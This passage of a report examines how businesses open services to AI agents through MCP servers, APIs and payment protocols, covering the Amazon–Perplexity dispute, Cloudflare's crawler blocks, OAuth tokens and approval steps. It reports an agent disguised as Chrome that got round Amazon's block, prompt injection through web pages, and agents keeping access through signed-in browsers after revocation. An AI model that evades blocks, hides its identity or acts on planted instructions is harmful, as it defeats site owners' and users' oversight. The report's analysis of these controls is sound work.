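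The servers also offered much less than the APIs. Among the 42 servers whose tools the researchers could compare with a complete machine-readable description of the API, the typical server covered 19% of the API's operations. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, and its MCP server has 51 tools. Slack, the workplace chat service, has over 200 API methods and eight MCP tools. Median coverage was 68% for APIs with up to 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300.

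Across the 42 APIs, developers built tools for 19% of the operations that only read data, but for under 7% of those that delete or destroy, and between about 3% and 6% of those that manage logins, permissions, user accounts and settings. The operations in this last group are the ones an AI would use to extend its own access. Leaving them out of the tool list is a weak safeguard, however, because any program with the right credentials can still call them through the API. The agents that Bechard and colleagues tested on ServiceNow got round missing tools by running a script.

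Much of this work therefore repackages functions that an agent that can write its own API requests could already use. It makes them easier to find and to call from an ordinary chatbot, but doesn't expand what the service allows.

That conclusion holds only for companies that had an API. Mastouri and colleagues studied only vendors with a publicly documented API, so a high figure was to be expected. That requirement excluded 114 of their 279 code repositories. Bloomberry likewise found that about half of the companies with an MCP server had no public API. Its example is a ski rental firm, which would never have built an API for programmers but might spend an afternoon building an MCP server if Claude could send it customers. These firms are opening something new to agents, although it is often small. The median server Bloomberry could inspect had five tools.

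### Who writes the servers

AI agents now help write most new servers. Stein searched the first month of each project's history for traces of a coding agent, such as a note naming Claude as co-author of a change or a settings file for Cursor, an AI code editor. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

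A single trace was enough to count a server, so the 62% includes servers that an agent wrote entirely and servers where it may have corrected one function. But a developer who copied code from a chatbot would leave no trace. Stein thinks the method underestimates AI's role.

AI now does a growing share of the writing that makes the world readable for AI, though people still hold the credentials and decide whether to publish a server. Where an API exists, very little writing may be needed. Mastouri and colleagues built a program that turns an API's machine-readable description into an MCP server, so a person only has to supply the credentials. They tested 2,190 of the resulting tools, from 77 APIs, and 76% worked. Most failures came from mistakes that affected a whole API, such as a description that omitted the login method. After the descriptions were repaired automatically, 94.2% worked.

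The amount of human effort is therefore a poor guide to how much could be opened to agents, or how soon. If a company has a well-described API but has published nothing for agents, the main thing missing is the company's consent.

### Servers inside companies

Public counts leave out servers that companies build for their own staff, which may get more use than the public ones. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) draws on accounts from 46 software engineers and an interview with Jeremiah Lowin, who created FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building servers. Lowin thought perhaps ten public servers were heavily used and the many others hardly at all. In his experience, the typical user wants to query the company's own data through an internal server, and is often not a programmer. Lowin's firm works with internal teams, so he may overestimate how common this use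 is. But David Soria Parra, MCP's co-creator, described the same pattern at a conference in April 2026, saying that companies were connecting MCP to their sales records, personnel systems and data warehouses every day, out of public view.

In one of the engineers' examples, customer-care staff at GetYourGuide, a travel booking company, can ask how many people were on a booking and whether it was refunded. In another, an electric aviation company was building a server to retrieve aircraft requirements from an old Siemens system that other software could hardly reach. Its engineer said the MCP specification of the time made it very difficult to control access to such sensitive data, so the server ran inside a trusted part of the network.

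Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and its software reads their files, turns their functions into MCP tools and uses a language model to write their descriptions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). The people responsible for each service keep control of it. Uber's agents were running more than 60,000 times a week. Amazon keeps a central registry of its internal servers, which it also uses to spot dangerous combinations, such as an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted text and send messages outside the company.

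Lee had these private databases in mind when he argued that no single AI could access the world's knowledge. A server behind a company's firewall opens them only to that company's agents, so one company's agents still cannot reach another's data. Within each company, though, a single agent is gaining access to much of what used to sit in separate systems.

### Factories, freight and power

Few of the public tools are for physical operations. In Stein's data, industry, logistics, health care and several other fields together account for 5% of the tools. When Chidambaram and colleagues grouped GitHub projects by subject, they found 15 topics, including email, stock trading and travel booking, but none for factories, freight or electricity. There may still be scattered examples, because a topic needed about 200 projects and more than a quarter of the projects fitted no topic. Engineering subjects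 such as energy, buildings and construction were somewhat more common in academic papers, accounting for 42 of the 773 that the researchers sorted.

Factories have had something like an API for years. Their machines run on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. Many controllers support OPC UA, a standard that lets other programs see a machine's measurements and settings and call its functions. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains that an MCP tool can wrap such a function, much as an official MCP server wraps a web API. The machine's manufacturer has already written most of the description the tool needs.

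Much of the published work so far consists of prototypes. *IndustriConnect* (2026) presents MCP servers for OPC UA and two other industrial protocols, tested on simulated equipment. On the simulated OPC UA machine, an agent can view eight read-only sensor readings, change six settings and call five functions. An operator's configuration determines whether the agent may write to the machine at all. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) examines how workers could use OPC UA to operate a machine by typing or speaking, and suggests that agents might also take over some of the supervision that operators do.

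Commercial products are beginning to follow. Siemens offers an MCP server for WinCC OA, its software for supervising plants, which connects shop-floor data to models such as Claude and Gemini. Siemens advertises troubleshooting in ordinary language and "controlled execution of operational commands", so the product is meant to let models issue commands as well as read data. Inductive Automation, a competitor, planned to release an MCP module for its own plant software, Ignition, in 2026. It has released a limited early version and now expects the full release in February 2027, according to a company reply in its forum thread *MCP Module Early Access*.

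Agents are also reaching factories through the engineers who program the controllers. Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent works directly in TIA Portal, the company's software for programming controllers, and carries out whole engineering tasks. According to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026), more than 100 customers in 19 countries tried it before its general release in April 2026. Such an agent can affect what a machine does without a live connection to it, because it helps write the machine's instructions.

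## Why organisations open their services and why some refuse

Siemens sells the software that its engineering agent operates, so an agent that saves engineers time gives them a reason to keep buying the software. Many other owners who open a service to agents also earn money from the service itself, so it matters little to them whether a person or a program places the order. The bicycle repair shop makes the same profit on a brake repair either way, and the ski rental firm in Bloomberry's survey would welcome any customer that Claude sent.

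Ease of use for agents may also come to decide which services get business. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that search engines could one day rank services' agents by how quickly they respond and how often they complete tasks with other agents. Sellers who believe this forecast have a reason to adapt their services early.

A publisher funded by advertising has the opposite problem, because it earns money when a person opens a recipe page and sees the advertisements. An agent that reads the page and reports the cooking time uses a little of the publisher's computing power and brings in no money. Publishers used to let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent readers back. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from mid-2025 that Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a website. It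 also cites a fall from 27% to 11% in the share of searchers who click the top result where the search engine adds AI answers. The first figure describes bulk crawling, so it is weak evidence about agents that open one page for one user, but the publisher loses the reader in both cases.

Large marketplaces earn money from advertising as well as sales. Amazon's advertising revenue reached $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Much of that revenue depends on people seeing sponsored products while they shop. Another company's shopping agent therefore threatens Amazon's advertising as well as its direct relationship with the customer, and it competes with Amazon's own shopping agents.

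### The Semantic Web and schema.org

Website owners have faced a similar choice before. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and two colleagues described a "Semantic Web", whose pages would carry labels that programs could interpret. In their opening example, a brother and sister have software agents arrange their mother's physiotherapy. The agents find clinics that her insurance covers, look up available appointments and fit them around the siblings' schedules. This is very similar to the repair-shop booking, except that it doesn't involve a language model.

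The clinic in that story would have had to label its services and appointments in a formal vocabulary when hardly any patients had an agent to read the labels. Programmers had little reason to write agents because so few pages were labelled. Libraries and biomedical researchers found uses for the technology, but most commercial sites did not use it.

Schema.org, the vocabulary that NLWeb relies on, did much better. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011 and rewarded sites that used it. A recipe site that labelled its pages could get a search listing with a photograph, a star rating and the cooking time, which made people more likely to click. In 2016 R. V. Guha and two colleagues reported that nearly a third of the pages in a sample of 10 billion contained schema.org labels. The vocabulary was also simpler than most Semantic Web formats, so the reward doesn't explain all of the difference.

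Search engines could also take the reward away. In 2023 Google stopped showing most sites' labelled questions and answers in its results, leaving many owners to maintain labels that no longer made their listings stand out.

Interfaces for agents include examples of both kinds. Most llms.txt files are like the clinic's labels, since almost nothing requests them. Servers for coding tools do have users, so their owners get something back. The history suggests that many owners will describe their services once a few popular assistants send business to those who do, and that the companies behind those assistants will strongly influence what the owners describe.

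### Twitter and Reddit close their APIs

An owner's reasons can change after it opens a service. While they were growing, Twitter and Reddit let outside developers build apps on their APIs. Some of these apps became popular replacements for the companies' own, and many did not show the companies' advertisements.

In January 2023 Twitter cut off apps that competed with its own. The following month it announced the end of free API access, and by the spring it was charging $100 a month for a basic plan and reportedly at least $42,000 a month for the largest users. Reddit announced that from July 2023 it would charge heavy users $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Christian Selig, who made a Reddit app called Apollo, said it had sent 7 billion requests in a month. At the new price, that many requests every month would have cost him about $20 million a year, and he shut the app down. Thousands of Reddit's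 forums closed for two days or more in protest, but the company kept its prices.

AI was part of the reason Reddit restricted free access to its data. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company did not need to give that data for free to some of the world's largest companies, which were using it to train models. Reddit later sold access to Google and OpenAI. The restriction therefore moved access from thousands of independent developers to a few large AI companies that could pay for it.

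### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon had never opened its shopping service to outside agents when its dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, began. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to buy something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The Assistant works inside her own Amazon account and needs no interface from Amazon.

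Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent shopping in customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to disclose the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got round the block.

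In the letter, Amazon bases its objections on its customers' interests. It says Comet might not pick the best price or delivery method, and didn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Security researchers had also found that attackers could use prompt injection and phishing against the browser. In a separate public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

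Perplexity replied that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results" and upsells (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity had a reason not to disclose its agent, because websites can easily block a browser whose agent is identified.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A district judge found the question close but in March 2026 ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended that order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

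The court's opinion, Smith's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the anti-hacking law applies to a person or company that enters a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the customer enters the store, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity's own servers never contact Amazon's. They were also reluctant to stretch a criminal law, because under Amazon's reading, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping with a crime. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too. They considered a somewhat worse shopping experience an abstract injury, and only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon's.

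The court's opinion on Amazon's injunction against Perplexity decides only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two laws on the evidence so far. The judges left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers itself. A footnote adds that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the opinion, concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

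Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

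By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Within days, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

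These facts don't settle whether Amazon is protecting its customers, its advertising, or both. Admitting a rival's agent that met its conditions and ignored its sponsored products would show that disclosure and security were the real obstacles. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors that it plans to work with outside agents, according to the newsletter article *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*. But a partnership could include terms that protect the advertising.

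Using contracts to restrict agents shifts risk towards customers, because they agreed to Amazon's terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raised this in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). If many sites restrict agents through their terms, people could break contracts they have never read just by using an ordinary assistant. Goldman also sees why the law might support a site owner that has clearly refused access, since owners need some power to turn away hostile traffic, but he expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

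### Cloudflare's blocks and charges

Publishers are too small to fight every AI company in court, but many of them use Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors. More than 16% of the world's internet traffic passes through it, according to Bandara and colleagues. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. According to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, the default covered crawlers that collect training data on websites new to Cloudflare.

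A year later Cloudflare let every customer set different rules for search, training and agents, according to its *Your site, your rules* (2026). From 15 September 2026, new sites block training crawlers and agents, but not search engines, on pages with advertisements unless the owner changes the setting, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026). This default fits site owners' incentives, since agents may benefit a page that sells something but not one that earns its money from advertising.

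Some crawlers collect pages for both search and AI training, so a publisher that blocked one could disappear from search results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a common approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site stay in search while refusing AI training.

Cloudflare is also changing how publishers get paid. It first charged AI companies for each page they crawled, but TechCentral.ie (2026) pointed out that a company can crawl an article once and use it a thousand times. The new method charges for each use, so at a rate of one cent, that article would earn $10 instead of one cent. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) put this method into public testing on 30 September. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing. The publisher has to rely on those reports, because Cloudflare can detect a crawler visiting a website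 but not what happens inside an AI company's systems. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in blocking crawlers, since a publisher has little to sell if its pages are free to take.

Bandara and colleagues think that blocking whole classes of agents is a mistake. They argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, provided that it identifies itself and doesn't send too many requests. It would also take on the person's obligations, so if she needs a subscription, so does her agent. This works well for a newspaper that charges its readers, but it is harder to apply to a free recipe site that earns its money from advertisements, because an agent can't look at them for the reader. The paper includes a free tier that limits how many requests an agent may send, which would keep the recipe site open to agents but wouldn't replace the lost advertising income.

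### Opening because a competitor has

Sellers may have mixed feelings about agents too. Customers who book through an agent don't browse, so the repair shop loses the chance to sell them a lock or a set of lights. The owner might open her bookings to agents anyway, because she fears losing customers to a shop that does.

Suppose a town has two repair shops, Canal Street Cycles and a rival. Each does 50 repairs a week at a profit of €20 per repair, for a weekly profit of €1,000. Opening to agents costs a shop €200 a week in upkeep and lost sales of accessories. If only one shop opens, 20 of the other's customers switch to it because they book everything through an agent. The open shop then does 70 repairs and makes 70 × €20 − €200 = €1,200, while the closed shop makes 30 × €20 = €600. If both open, nobody switches, and each makes €800. The table gives the weekly profits, with Canal Street's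 first.

| | Rival stays closed | Rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| **Canal Street stays closed** | €1,000, €1,000 | €600, €1,200 |
| **Canal Street opens** | €1,200, €600 | €800, €800 |

Canal Street and its rival each make €200 more by opening, whatever the other does. So both open, and each ends up €200 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on three amounts. Let *g* be the profit from customers who switch to the only open shop (€400 here), and *c* the cost of opening (€200). A shop gains by opening whenever *g* is greater than *c*. Let *n* be the profit each shop makes from new business when both are open, such as repairs that people would otherwise have put off. If both open, each shop's profit changes by *n* − *c* compared with neither opening. In the example, *n* is zero. If agents brought each shop more than 10 extra repairs a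 week, both would make more profit than if neither had opened.

The same calculation helps explain Amazon's refusal. Most of its customers would probably stay if their agents couldn't shop there, so *g* is small, while *c* includes part of a very large advertising business. A small shop has far less advertising to protect and is more likely to lose customers to competitors if it refuses agents. When both shops open to agents, customers may be better off even if the shops are not, because customers save time and buy fewer accessories on impulse.

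To show that sellers are under this kind of pressure, researchers would have to distinguish it from ordinary enthusiasm. They could test whether shops open to AI agents sooner after a local competitor does, compared with similar shops elsewhere. They could also check whether the first shop's gains in sales match its rivals' losses, and ask owners whether they would prefer that no shop had opened to agents.

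No published study seems to have done any of this, and the indirect evidence is thin. The number of company-run servers Bloomberry found more than tripled in six months, but that would happen whether owners were eager or afraid. Linehan thought most of the people looking for llms.txt files that didn't exist were marketers checking on competitors. That suggests firms watch each other, though it doesn't show that they regret what they then do.

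Publishers face a similar problem in reverse. A publisher that blocks AI companies on its own may lose its place in AI answers to a competitor, but if thousands block together, AI companies have more reason to pay. A shared default, which the two repair shops lack, helps publishers block together without each having to trust the others.

### How voluntary the opening is

If the repair shop's owner builds her server to attract more customers, that is voluntary legibility in Lee's sense. If she builds it because her rival did, she is still acting in her own interest and without orders, but she might have preferred never to face the choice.

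Many owners never choose whether to open their sites to agents. Wix writes an llms.txt file for every site it hosts, and Cloudflare blocks agents on new sites' advertising pages, so an owner who never looks at the settings may have both defaults on the same site. A few suppliers can therefore open or close a large part of the web, and the number of open or closed sites is a poor measure of what their owners want.

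Amazon chose to refuse agents, but customers used them on its site anyway. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, points out that an agent in the browser uses the same links and buttons as a person, so people can use AI on a site "whether the site wants them to or not." In such cases the customer decides to bring in the agent, and the site's owner may struggle to prevent it with anti-hacking law, at least in the Ninth Circuit.

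Companies that open their services to agents may find it hard to stop, even though no government is forcing them to do it. If a shop opened its server to keep customers, it would lose those customers by closing it while a rival's stayed open.

### Keeping descriptions up to date

An organisation has to keep the description of its service up to date. If the repair shop stops servicing gears, someone has to change the tool definition, or agents will keep booking gear repairs. The formats also change, and MCP's maintainers eventually remove old features, so a server that nobody updates may stop working with new assistants.

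Software can do some of this. A WebMCP tool based on a booking form changes along with the form, and coding agents can update a server when the API behind it changes. But neither the browser nor the coding agent can detect that the mechanic has left, so someone has to record it.

Owners probably maintain a description better when more people use it. Errors can survive in a description that few agents read, like the outdated llms.txt file that Common Crawl found, and the Semantic Web's labels had the same weakness. The owner of an MCP server that takes 50 bookings a week hears about mistakes sooner, because customers turn up at the wrong time. Busy interfaces should therefore stay fairly accurate while neglected ones go out of date, so the number of published descriptions is a poor guide to how much of the world agents can read.

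If an AI copied every description today, some parts of the copy would stay useful much longer than others. The structure of a large company's API may hardly change for years. Reddit posts from before July 2023 are as useful for training as they ever were, whatever Reddit charges for new requests. A repair shop's list of available appointments is useless a week later, and only the shop can supply a current one.

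## Permission, human approval and withdrawal of access

The bicycle repair shop's server checks a credential on every call to confirm that the sender has permission. This credential is separate from the description of `cancel_booking`, so the shop can safely show the description to strangers. An AI that had copied every published tool description would know how to cancel a booking, but the server could still refuse its call.

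For services on the internet, MCP uses OAuth, an older standard that lets a person give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes OAuth optional, so a server with nothing private to protect can accept calls from anyone. Servers on the user's computer don't use OAuth and instead take their credentials from the computer's settings.

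### One authorisation, step by step

Suppose the customer wants to check her bookings, and her assistant has never used her account at the shop.

1. The assistant calls the shop's server without a credential. The server refuses and points to a document that names its authorisation server, the system that handles sign-in. The shop may run this system itself or leave it to another company.
2. The assistant identifies itself to the authorisation server, for example with the address of a public file that describes it. The two need no earlier arrangement.
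3. The assistant opens a browser window. The customer signs in there and approves the access. The assistant never sees her password.
4. The authorisation server sends back a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that serves as its credential. The assistant must also produce a secret that it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
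5. The assistant repeats its call with the token attached, and attaches it to every later call.

The customer's token might have these limits:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Where it works | Canal Street Cycles' booking server only |
| Whose account | Customer 2217 |
| What it allows | Viewing bookings |
| When it expires | One hour after issue |

The shop's server must reject a token that has expired or was meant for another server. If the assistant tries to cancel a booking with a token that doesn't allow it, the server should reply that the token lacks the necessary scope (the term for what a token allows) and name the scope it needs. The assistant can then ask the customer to approve the wider access. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorisation server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer, who may still turn away someone with a valid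 passport. For example, the repair shop could refuse all cancellations on the day of the repair, even if the token allows them.

A stolen one-hour access token stops working within an hour. So that the customer doesn't have to sign in every hour, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for new access tokens. Revoking access means cancelling the refresh token, and ideally the current access token too. If the shop's server checks only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, the current access token will keep working for up to an hour after it is cancelled.

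Dissanayaka describes a token as the customer's authority on loan. But the customer consents only once, and the assistant may use the token hundreds of calls later in ways she never pictured. Even when a valid token proves that she granted access, she may not want the call the assistant is making with it.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

Most of this process predates the specification of 28 July 2026. For instance, the procedure for requesting wider scopes dates from the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol. Dissanayaka calls the July release a "decisive security-hardening pass", but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the authorisation changes as minor.

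The main change protects assistants that deal with many authorisation servers. A dishonest server could trick an assistant into handing over a code issued by an honest one. The assistant must now record which authorisation server it is sending the customer to, and check that the name in the reply matches before it redeems the code. The protection is incomplete because the specification only recommends that authorisation servers include their names in replies. The maintainers expect to make this compulsory in a later version.

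Assistants must also keep credentials from different authorisation servers separate. The public description file is replacing an older method, in which an assistant registered separately with each authorisation server. These changes make it harder to misdirect a credential, but the customer and the shop still decide how much access to grant.

### Authority to pay

Permission to use a shop's server doesn't determine whether an agent may spend money, or how much. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's permission to spend in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised. Nishant Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its work on replacing passwords, explains that a checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy and a payment mandate covers how the user wants to pay.

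If the customer is present, she sees the final basket, say a set of bicycle lights for €45, and approves both the purchase and the payment. If she won't be present, she first signs "open" mandates that set limits. According to the payments company Eco, these can specify the shops, acceptable items, budget, payment method and dates. They also identify the agent by its cryptographic key. When the agent finds suitable lights, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

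Verifiable Intent, a related system from Mastercard and Google, lets the shop and the card issuer check what the customer approved, while each sees only the details it needs. Such records would help more in a dispute over whether the agent overspent than in one over lights that met every condition but didn't fit the customer's handlebars.

Limits that cover several purchases are harder to enforce. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the agent spends $70, $90 and $100, a fourth purchase of $60 brings the total to $320. The card is still valid, and the fourth shop can't see the other three purchases. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has proposed a shared service where payment companies could look up the customer's instructions.

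The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe launched and Meta has since joined, puts the limits into the payment credential. The agent pays with a Shared Payment Token and never sees the card number. Zinc's *What is ACP* describes the token as usable once, for a limited time and up to a set amount. The ACP site says any agent can call a shop's checkout, but the shop may accept or decline each agent or transaction.

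Neither protocol is final. The FIDO Alliance announced that Google had given it AP2 and that version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is absent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning AP2 and other contributions into specifications. EMVCo (2026) published a draft of its own framework on 1 September and asked for comments by the end of that month. ACP's latest specification is dated 17 April 2026, according to Stripe's documentation page *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Eco reports that ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the first feature to use ACP, closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it.

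People are already buying things through agents without waiting for the standards. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse assistant, with purchases averaging more than $200. An agent that signs in to a shop as the customer can use her saved card without any mandate. The shop then has no separate record of what she told the agent to buy.

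### How often applications ask for approval

A token limits what an agent may do at the shop. The application on the customer's side can add another check by asking her before each call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined how many applications do this. The researchers searched GitHub for open-source applications that connect to MCP servers, left out very small projects and those with fewer than 10 stars, and analysed the remaining 1,723. They used a language model to classify each application's code. On 50 applications the researchers had labelled themselves, the model was right 98.3% of the time, excluding cases it marked as unsure.

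| Control in the code | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets users switch servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| Requires approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has all three | 32.3% |
| Has neither switches nor approval | 20.0% |

The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was logging and switches without an approval step. The user decides beforehand which tools the model may use, and the model then runs them without asking. One decision can cover many tools, so if the customer switches on the repair shop's server to check prices, she may also switch on `cancel_booking`.

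The 37.2% is a share of applications, not of tool calls or users. The study counts a project with ten users the same as one with a million, and leaves out closed products such as Claude Desktop. It measures whether the code contains an approval step, not how often people see that step or refuse permission. One application counted as requiring approval, 5ire, lets the user choose "always" for a tool, which then runs without further approval, so in that respect the figure overstates how much people supervise.

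It may also make some applications look more careless than they are. More than a fifth of the sample are tools that developers use to build or test AI systems, and approval matters less for an application that only looks things up. A service can also have its own check. Supabase, for example, plans to ask before running a query that would delete data. An application that never asks for approval is still limited to what the server allows its token to do.

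The figure does establish that in most of these applications, the model's request alone is enough to run a tool the user has switched on. If the model reads a web page containing planted, misleading instructions, the user gets no chance to stop the resulting call. She may also lack a full record to check later, because the 90.8% reported by Majeed and colleagues includes applications that log only part of the process, such as connections or errors.

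### Why structured calls can help oversight

A tool call is easier to supervise than a series of clicks. When an agent cancels a repair through MCP, the shop can record the tool, the booking number, the account and the time. If the agent uses the website instead, the shop may see only page requests that look like the customer's own. The agent's records may include screenshots and mouse positions, but someone has to interpret them to work out what happened.

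The shop can also set rules for named functions, such as allowing each account three bookings a day. Since July, requests to remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have had to carry the tool's name in a header, outside the main message. A gateway, a checkpoint in front of a company's servers, can therefore block `cancel_booking` without opening the message. An agent can't evade the block by putting `find_free_slots` in the header, because the server rejects requests whose header and message don't match. The specification also standardises the labels for tracing a call from the assistant through the server to any other system the call triggers, according to the MCP maintainers' announcement of the release candidate.

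The tools that make agents most capable can be the hardest to supervise by name, because the name may reveal little about what the agent is doing. The single general tool that worked so well for Bechard and colleagues' agents has the same name whether the agent reads a record or deletes one, so a supervisor has to inspect the inputs. Developers can copy some of these inputs into headers too. With a tool that operates a web browser, even the inputs may show only that the agent clicked on something.

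Stein, who found a shift towards general-purpose tools and tools that take actions, proposes that governments monitor the tools available to agents as well as the models' outputs. A financial regulator could watch public registries for new payment tools and examine the risky ones before many people use them. This would be fairly cheap because much of the code is public. But a registry shows only what agents could do, and it misses the servers that companies build for their own staff. A government would need companies' logs to track actual use, and those logs contain a lot of information about customers and employees.

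### The pressure for standing permissions

Approving an agent's actions takes the user's time. If an office agent makes 300 calls a day and its user takes five seconds to approve each one, she spends 25 minutes a day on approvals. Before long she may stop reading the requests, or choose "always" so that the agent no longer has to ask.

Absent users are a bigger problem. An agent that needs a wider scope at two in the morning has to wait for someone to wake up, unless the user granted that scope in advance. The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens and step-by-step requests for access to matter more as agents keep working long after people have left. Refresh tokens let an agent replace an expiring credential, but someone still has to approve each new kind of access. The easiest way to keep the agent working is to grant it more access at the start than it needs.

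In an organisation with 5,000 employees and 20 services, individual consent would take up to 100,000 separate approvals. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in 2026, lets an administrator decide instead. The company's identity provider, which manages its staff logins, then connects each employee's assistant to the services that her groups and roles allow, without a consent screen for each one. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Claude and Visual Studio Code were among the first applications, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement. The project's documentation, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, still describes individual consent as ideal for consumers.

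This helps the company's security staff, who can apply one policy, see every decision in one audit trail, and prevent employees from mixing personal and work accounts. But they set up many of the roles with people in mind. An accountant may have the right to open every invoice from the past ten years, and nobody worries because she will only open a few. Her agent could read them all in an afternoon. Unless the administrator gives the agent less access than she has, connecting it lets her do more in practice with the same permissions.

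### When withdrawal is easy and when it is costly

Technically, an owner can often withdraw access within minutes. The repair shop can switch off its server, remove one tool or reject one assistant's tokens. A company that manages access centrally can remove a service for all its staff in one place. It can also limit access, for instance by letting agents read the accounts but not change them.

Revoking a token doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The customer may get a refund for the wrong lights, but a company can't take back records that an outsider has copied. The agent may also have another way in. If an employee's browser is still signed in to the accounts system, an agent that controls the browser can keep using that system after the administrator removes the MCP connection. To shut an agent out completely, the company has to find and revoke every credential the agent can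 use.

The cost of withdrawing access depends mostly on how much work relies on the agent. If the repair shop gets five of its 50 weekly bookings through agents, at a profit of €20 each, closing the server costs it at most €100 a week. If it gets 40 that way, it could lose up to €800 a week. Some of those customers would phone instead if someone still answered. If the owner no longer employed a receptionist because agents handled the bookings, she would have to hire one before she could safely close the server.

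Sellers can lose access too. Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* reports that businesses are wary of "zombie integrations", which they build for one AI company's agent and which become obsolete when that company changes course. The closure of Instant Checkout probably did little damage, since few merchants were using it. A similar closure could put a shop out of business if the assistant supplied half of its orders.

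Dependence on agents can be harder to see inside a company. At Honeycomb, where agents make nearly a fifth of interactive queries, engineers could presumably go back to writing those queries themselves. But a firm whose agents have matched invoices to orders for three years may have nobody left who knows which suppliers routinely bill twice. Its administrator can still revoke the agents' access with one setting, but the matching would stop at once, and invoices would pile up while the firm trained new staff. Keeping a few people in practice would shorten the interruption, but the firm would have to pay them even while the agents work well.

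## How much local knowledge an interface can carry

A clerk may know which suppliers bill twice without ever having written it down, and the bicycle mechanic has similar knowledge. The repair shop's server lists free slots and the price of a brake repair for an agent, but it doesn't list which customers usually turn up late or which old wheel will fall apart when someone starts work on it. An interface could carry some of this knowledge, depending on what kind it is.

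| Kind of knowledge | Example at the repair shop | How an agent could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | Free slots, prices, past bookings | The server returns them |
| Written procedures | No cracked frames; a service takes two days | The owner puts them in a tool description or a skill |
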